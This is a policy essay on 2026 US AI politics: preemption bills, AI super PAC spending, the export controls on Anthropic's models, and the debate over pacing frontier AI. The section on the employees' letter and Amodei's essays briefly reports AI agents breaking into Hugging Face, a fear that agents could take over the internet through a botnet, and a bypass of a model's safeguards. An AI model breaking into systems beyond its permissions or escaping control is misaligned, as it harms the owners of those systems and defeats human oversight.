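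In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single, light-touch national standard for AI. House Republican leaders endorsed the idea at once, but AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) noted that a bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first detailed draft on 4 June. The 269-page text would have placed a three-year block on state laws about how developers build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them.

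In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Scott Wiener had dropped outside audits between SB 1047 and SB 53, so the draft would have been stricter than California's law for the largest companies. But the audit requirement would have expired along with the ban on state laws. Labour unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours, and Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026) reported that 36 state attorneys general had signed a joint statement against broad preemption.

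Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding duties for developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed changing it so that federal law would set only a minimum, or "floor". If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an accident, for example, a state could set a shorter deadline.

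| A state's own deadline | If federal law replaces state law | If federal law is a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 15 days | 3 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| None | 15 days | 15 days |

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

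### One rule or fifty

A developer trains a model once and offers it in every state. If one large state requires an audit, the developer has to audit the same model that people in every other state use. Companies can often satisfy several laws by obeying the strictest, so the strictest large state may in effect set the rules for the whole country, and voters in the other 49 states cannot vote out its legislators. This is the best argument for a national rule, and it resembles the case for letting California overrule Atherton on housing.

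Industry groups usually make a different argument, about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so most of the saving would disappear if state laws barely slow adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that CCIA supplied the assumptions itself.

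The number of bills is also a poor measure of the burden on developers. Many state laws cover particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes or worker surveillance, and a law like the June draft would leave them in place. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom made a better point in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). He said preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws.

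The states' best reply is that Congress has not passed a general AI law, so a moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them. California required Atherton to plan for homes when it overruled the town, but the 2025 moratorium would have overruled California without requiring anything of AI developers.

States can also try different rules, as Jezos praised them for doing during Covid-19, and a bad state law does less damage than a bad national one. Republicans have passed some of the state laws too. Republican-run Texas prohibits the development of AI that encourages suicide and requires health care providers to tell patients when the providers are using AI. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, added that a divided Congress might be unable to update a national law after passing it.

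State experiments with regulation work less well for frontier models than for chatbots in clinics, because a dangerous model trained in one state can do harm in all of them. This favours a national rule for developers, provided it imposes real duties, but there is much less reason to stop states from regulating how people use AI. Unlike the moratorium, the June draft roughly separated the development of AI from its use.

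### Leading the Future

In August 2025 a16z acted on its promise in the Little Tech agenda to take sides in elections. The firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put about $100 million into launching Leading the Future, Fortune (2025) reported. Brockman was an odd partner for a firm that claims to speak for Little Tech, since OpenAI is the best-known AI company.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) compiled the filings up to 31 March 2026.

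| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz | $25 million |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million |
| Everyone else | About $0.5 million |
| Total | $75.5 million |

Andreessen and Horowitz had supplied two thirds of the money, up from half at the end of 2025, a share based on figures NOTUS took from the earlier filing. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network claims to have raised much more, over $140 million by April 2026. Part of the difference may be pledges, or gifts to its non-profit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

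The super PAC passes money to two affiliates, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It gave each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026 and had $31.5 million left, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A pro-data-centre arm called Building the Future joined in the autumn. Andreessen is a more plausible source for these names than for Vance's speech because he funds the network, but his funding does not show that he chose them.

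John O'Farrell, a16z's first general partner, publicly criticised the firm's political spending in June, according to Miller's *Andreessen Horowitz Faces Backlash Over Political Donations Targeting AI Regulation* (2026).

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The network's first major target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws.

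Think Big spent more than $8 million against Bores, according to federal records reviewed in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). He lost the Democratic primary in June to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, and blamed AI "oligarchs". NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a network that wants stricter AI rules, spent $15 million on his behalf. The attacks may have hurt him, but his loss is weak evidence that money decided the race, because nearly twice as much outside AI money was spent for him as against him.

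Anthropic contributed about half of the $80 million that Public First Action, part of this network, had raised. Andreessen's bootlegger model could apply to both networks, since a leading AI company was paying to elect people who would regulate AI, and Leading the Future's main donors would profit from lighter rules. A smaller group, the Guardrails Alliance, presented itself as a populist alternative to the industry's money.

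The Bores race also hurt the winning side's fundraising. OpenAI's staff objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he would not give again.

### The 2026 elections

In the spring primaries, Leading the Future spent $1.4 million on four Texas Republicans, all of whom won or reached a run-off, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. It also helped the Democrat Melissa Bean win her primary in Illinois.

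The figures NDTV Profit published after the November elections look good for the network as well.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future won about 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation) reports that, by WIRED's count, most of those in close contests lost. The network put more than $4 million into South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost her seat. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which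 found that the two AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

Leading the Future also could not rely on the winners it backed to oppose state AI rules. It spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Donalds then came out in favour of such rules. Scott Wiener, whose bill a16z had fought in 2024, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

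The whole country swung to the Democrats, so it would be wrong to attribute the Republicans' defeat to AI. But two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes of all kinds in this election, mostly to Republicans. Both men will now face a Congress that is less friendly to them.

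Jesse Hunt, the super PAC's spokesman, found some comfort in Senate procedure, pointing out that AI regulation needs 60 votes there. That threshold comes from the filibuster, which Ezra Klein wanted to abolish in 2020. The filibuster also makes it harder to pass the preemption law the industry wants.

### The June 2026 restrictions

The government that a16z had helped elect also began to place its own restrictions on AI models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump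 had postponed an earlier, broader draft in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

Ten days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government had never before applied export controls to AI models in this way, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

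Lutnick's letter cited a fear that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details. The company believed that officials were reacting to a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It considered the bypass minor because other public models could find the same software flaws. The administration, however, accused Anthropic of "recklessness". A Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

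Lutnick let about 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic promised closer cooperation. His letter reserved the right to impose them again, as the law firm Spencer Fane noted. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, which OpenAI said the government had requested. A White House official said in July that no permission was "required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI opened the model to the public that week. The request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government impose controls on Anthropic, which had refused a request to withdraw its models.

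Dean Ball, who had written most of the Action Plan, called this a licensing system in all but name, whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. Masnick went further in Techdirt, arguing that Trump had carried out a cruder version of what Andreessen and Horowitz accused Biden of planning. He found no sign that either man regretted his choice, and concluded that they had wanted access to a president all along. On the podcast, they had complained at length that Biden would not meet them. Masnick also quoted the investor Jason Calacanis, who said that business people would rather pay for access to a president than have one ignore their calls.

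Masnick is right about the contradiction, because forcing a company to withdraw a product overnight conflicts with the Little Tech agenda much more than Biden's reporting rule did. Masnick's conclusion about motives is weaker. Silence can have many explanations, Calacanis does not speak for a16z, and the firm's objections to Biden's tax and cryptocurrency policies had nothing to do with frontier models.

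The restrictions also applied to only two of the largest AI companies and lasted less than three weeks in each case. According to a later Techdirt article, the government's testing scheme will leave out open models, which many start-ups depend on. An investor could have disliked everything Trump did in June and still preferred him to Biden.

Benedict Evans (2026), a technology analyst who used to work at a16z, mocked safety advocates for demanding restrictions and then objecting when they came. He also criticised the technology figures who had told people to vote for Trump. His charge against safety advocates is only partly fair to Anthropic, which had asked for a law with clear, public standards for blocking unsafe models.

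Small companies have the most to lose from the lack of such standards. When the criteria are secret and keep changing, firms that can call the White House, such as a16z, have an advantage over most start-ups, which lack that access. Officials who decide company by company, without published rules, are also especially open to the regulatory capture that Andreessen complained about in 2020.

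## The 2026 calls to slow AI and the replies to them

In 2023 Andreessen divided the people who wanted to slow AI into "Baptists", who were sincere, and "bootleggers", who were self-interested. In 2026, over a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow AI, and the head of one of those companies wrote two essays on how to do it.

### The employees' letter

The employees published their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories at launch included chief executives and chief scientists, and came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They wrote that the leading companies might soon automate AI research, and that society "may need the option to buy time"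 (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the workers wanted to be able to slow AI if it ever became necessary. They did not ask for a pause, whereas the open letter of March 2023 had demanded one immediately, for six months. The new letter is closer to Vitalik Buterin's pause button, since both would have people build a way to slow AI before deciding whether to use it.

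The signatories do not fit either of Andreessen's categories well. They build AI, and many presumably own shares in companies that a slowdown could hurt. A freeze might benefit employees of a leading company if it preserved that company's lead, but it would then hurt Meta's employees, because Meta was behind. Still, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter by the next day, so the leading companies evidently saw little threat in it.

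Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the difficulty of slowing down in its headline. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but one that slows down alone may lose its customers to the others.

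### Amodei's case for pacing

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that this had made progress much faster since the summer. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

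Amodei did not show how he arrived at that forecast, but he did give it a date. Andreessen had complained in 2023 that warnings about AI came without one. If nobody slows down and the models of September 2027 are nowhere near able to do this, the forecast will have been wrong.

Amodei also agreed with part of what opponents of the 2023 pause had said. He thought a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Researchers have plenty to study in today's models, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Nick Bostrom's paper on timing had also favoured pausing late, once researchers have something close to the dangerous system. Amodei did not estimate the reduction in risk, so his essay does not show whether a delay would save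 more lives than would be lost by waiting. He took the harm of delay seriously, as his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that an employee has.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
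3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this would let others check what Anthropic did, but would not slow the company down.

### Sacks tells them to go ahead

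Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also agreed, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for AI, disagreed. He told a conference on 15 September to "run as fast as you can," according to a Guardian report quoted by Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

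Andreessen, a16z's partners and the founders of e/acc appear to have published no substantial reply to the letter or to either essay. Other people replied using Andreessen's arguments. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) answered Amodei with Andreessen's 2024 story that Biden officials wanted two or three large companies to control AI.

The most important reply from Andreessen's side came from David Sacks, who chairs the presidential science council on which Andreessen sits. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post of 13 September. Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", saying their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. He thought they also had commercial reasons to do so, because customers want reliable products and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to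 huge lawsuits. He accused them of wanting a cartel, a licensing process that would replace product liability, and friendly evaluators to police their competitors. If they did not slow down on their own, he wrote, people would know that their calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

Sacks was right that no law prevents a company from slowing down alone, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. But he dismissed the competition-law problem too quickly. Within days, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged deal to slow AI down, as NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reported. His own advice raises the same problem. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it", but an agreement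 between two dominant companies to hold back a product is very close to the cartel he objected to.

Donald Trump rejected the proposed slowdown. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He also wrote that only China was happy about the proposal, but the Chinese foreign ministry had responded by complaining about "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Trump's own administration had held AI back in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

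### An accord with no penalties

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

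Trump refused to slow AI but did not reject all oversight, as the accord shows. Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In October Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new AI task force. Mowshowitz, who wants far stricter rules than Trump does, was pleased with the choice in *AI #189*.

But an auditor who finds a problem can do little if the company ignores the report. Dave Karpf, who had criticised Andreessen's manifesto, raised this objection to Amodei's plan before anyone signed the accord. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish banks that disobey them. He also pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut.

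### Five principles and a speed limit

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) addressed the lack of penalties by asking for a law and set out five principles for it. Hot Air, a conservative site that strongly opposes the principles, has a detailed summary.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally |
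| Testing and auditing | Have government or licensed testers examine models, and let the government block dangerous ones |
| Embedded evaluators | Put government or licensed evaluators inside every frontier company |
| Speed limit | Stop a much more capable new model from helping to improve later models for 60 to 90 days at first |
| Pacing | Let an agency block any model above a set level of capability until its developer meets safety and security requirements |

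Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He compared the speed limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

In an invented example, a company needs 120 days to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the next. The table shows the day each model is finished, assuming that work on its successor stops during the waiting period.

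| | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Second model | 180 | 194 | 240 | 270 |
| Third model | 210 | 238 | 330 | 390 |
| Fourth model | 225 | 267 | 405 | 495 |
| Fifth model | 233 | 289 | 473 | 593 |

Without a wait, the company would produce an endless series of models before day 240, which is the runaway process that Amodei fears. With a 60-day wait, it could never finish more than about six a year, however good its models became at research. The real delay would be shorter than the table shows, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. The rule therefore slows development only a little while models take months to build, but a great deal once they take days. If recursive self-improvement turns out to be slow, as sceptics expect, the rule will have little effect.

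Anthropic had begun to follow some of the principles without a law. From mid-October, it gave six METR researchers access similar to an employee's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. It bars the use of a new model that advances the frontier in work on later models for 14 days, except for safety research. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* adds that Anthropic had moved some staff to safety and security work and planned to move another 100.

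That partly answers Sacks's dare, since Anthropic did go ahead. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay uses up half of it. Google, whose AI chief had endorsed pacing, released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

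However, the delay was only six weeks, and Amodei had wanted a year or two. It was also less than a quarter of the shortest waiting period he wants Congress to impose. Anthropic released two new models in November, the month its shares began trading. One critic quoted by Hot Air suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and described the delay as restraint. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, but outsiders cannot easily tell caution from lateness, though evaluators inside the company might be able to.

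### Would slower AI protect the leaders?

The cartel objection is more serious than most online versions of it suggest, and it does not depend on Amodei being insincere. A leading company already has one of the best products, so if the law stops everyone from improving, its customers have less reason to leave and it can spend less on research. Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commission member appointed by Biden, told NPR that rivals who cannot compete on quality have to sell themselves to the leader or close. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned that a private agreement to slow down would lock in the companies with the most money and computing power.

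Whether they are right depends on the kind of slowdown. David Bellamy, a researcher at a smaller AI institute, estimated in the same article that the institute's model was about six months behind the leaders. If a rule halved everyone's speed, his institute would need a year to reach the leaders' current level, and the leaders could sell the better product until then. If a rule instead stopped the leaders at a certain capability level until they improved their safeguards, his institute could catch up in the meantime. It would then need good safeguards of its own, which might be hard to afford.

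Amodei's second essay favours the rule based on capability levels. The speed limit also seems to apply mainly to models that advance the frontier, so it would slow the leaders more than their followers. The objection is much stronger against the second step of his September plan, in which companies would agree among themselves how fast to go.

Critics also say that the rules would cover small companies. One quoted by Hot Air complained that sample legislation circulated by Anthropic defined a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and about a hundredth of what today's best models need. At the prices SB 1047 assumed in 2024, that much training would cost around $10 million, which many start-ups can afford. But according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework Anthropic published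 in June covers a developer only if it also has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The companies in this table are invented.

| | Largest model | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $40 million | $150 million | No |
| Well-funded laboratory | 5 × 10^26 | $50 million | $1.5 billion | Yes |
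| Market leader | 10^27 | $40 billion | $20 billion | Yes |

The rules would exempt nearly all of what a16z calls Little Tech if they used both tests. The critics would be right about a law that used only the number of calculations, because it would cover much of Little Tech.

Foreign competition makes a cartel harder to run. Hot Air itself points out that American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, whose open-weight models can be up to 30 times cheaper. If American companies held back their products to keep prices high, customers could switch to those models. A slowdown would protect Anthropic only if the government also weakened the company's Chinese rivals, and Amodei does support tighter limits on the chips they can buy. He has a separate reason, which is to stop China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown, but the limits would also help Anthropic's business.

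The evaluators' independence is a bigger problem. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that METR takes no money from AI companies but gets some from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, it says, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. The article also says that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years as another evaluator. That is an average of $200 million a year, which gives Accenture an obvious reason to keep Anthropic happy, though none of this shows that either organisation would hide a problem. Amodei promised that evaluators could publish unfavourable findings without Anthropic's approval, and he now wants governments to supply or license evaluators. It would help more if an agency chose the evaluators and paid them from a charge on the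 whole industry.

Evaluators' limited access has also been a problem. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

The best evidence of what Anthropic wants from a law is a draft bill that it showed to members of Congress and which leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes the bill as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Anthropic's draft would have overridden much state law, and according to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had worked for SB 1047, it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. Calvin listed the draft, along with a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", among actions that seemed to conflict with the company's stated purpose.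 Amodei replied by listing choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies.

In the November essay, he wrote that a federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. He was rejecting one of the things Sacks had accused him of wanting, and moving some distance from his own company's draft. The draft supports the suspicion that Anthropic protects its own interests. It fits the cartel theory less well, because a bootlegger would want strict rules, and Anthropic had privately proposed rules that critics found too lenient on large developers like itself.

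Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, worried about central control, much as e/acc's founders had. He objected that Amodei spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off, and called the plan "Skynet with a press office". Amodei answers that the government would have to follow a defined administrative process before blocking a model. That would improve on the abrupt order Anthropic received in June.

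### The bills before Congress

At the beginning of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI safety, and the main proposals differed widely.

| Proposal | What it would do | Position at the start of December |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Set federal duties for developers in place of some state ones | Sponsors divided over letting states go further |
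| Thune and Klobuchar's bill | Regulate AI, with details still to come | Reported in September as being drafted |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Ban superintelligent AI permanently | Proposed |
| Amodei's five principles | Testing, evaluators, a speed limit and power to block models | An outline for legislation |

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, answered the second essay on the day it appeared. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei's opponents therefore disagree about whether he would regulate far too much or far too little.

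David McGarry, who opposes pacing and wants one light federal standard, counted Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson among those resisting pacing in September. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, when any bills the old Congress has not passed will lapse. Trump can still veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a strict law would need many Republican votes. The proposals for testing and evaluators have the best chance, since Trump has already endorsed a voluntary version of them. The speed limit is the least likely to pass because he has repeatedly said that America must not slow down.

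### Two kinds of building

The people who signed the July letter do build technology, contrary to Beff Jezos's complaint that those who want to slow it down "aren't builders". Amodei defines pacing as "building AI at a balanced rate". Both sides now talk about building but mean different things by it. Huang wants more capable models, and the data centres to run them, as soon as possible. Advocates of pacing also want people to build tests for dangerous abilities, systems that catch agents breaking their limits, and better protection against theft and hacking.

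The two kinds of building compete for the same engineers and computers, as Anthropic's plan to move 100 people shows. They also depend on each other. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems through its security work, and a company with that many flaws could have its most valuable model stolen.

No instrument can yet measure AI research from a distance, so an agreement with China to limit the speed of that research would rest mostly on trust. Amodei's model for an international speed limit is SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missile launchers, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground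 nuclear tests because nobody could reliably detect them from abroad. Evaluators working inside a company can see what its computers are doing, but China is unlikely to let them in.
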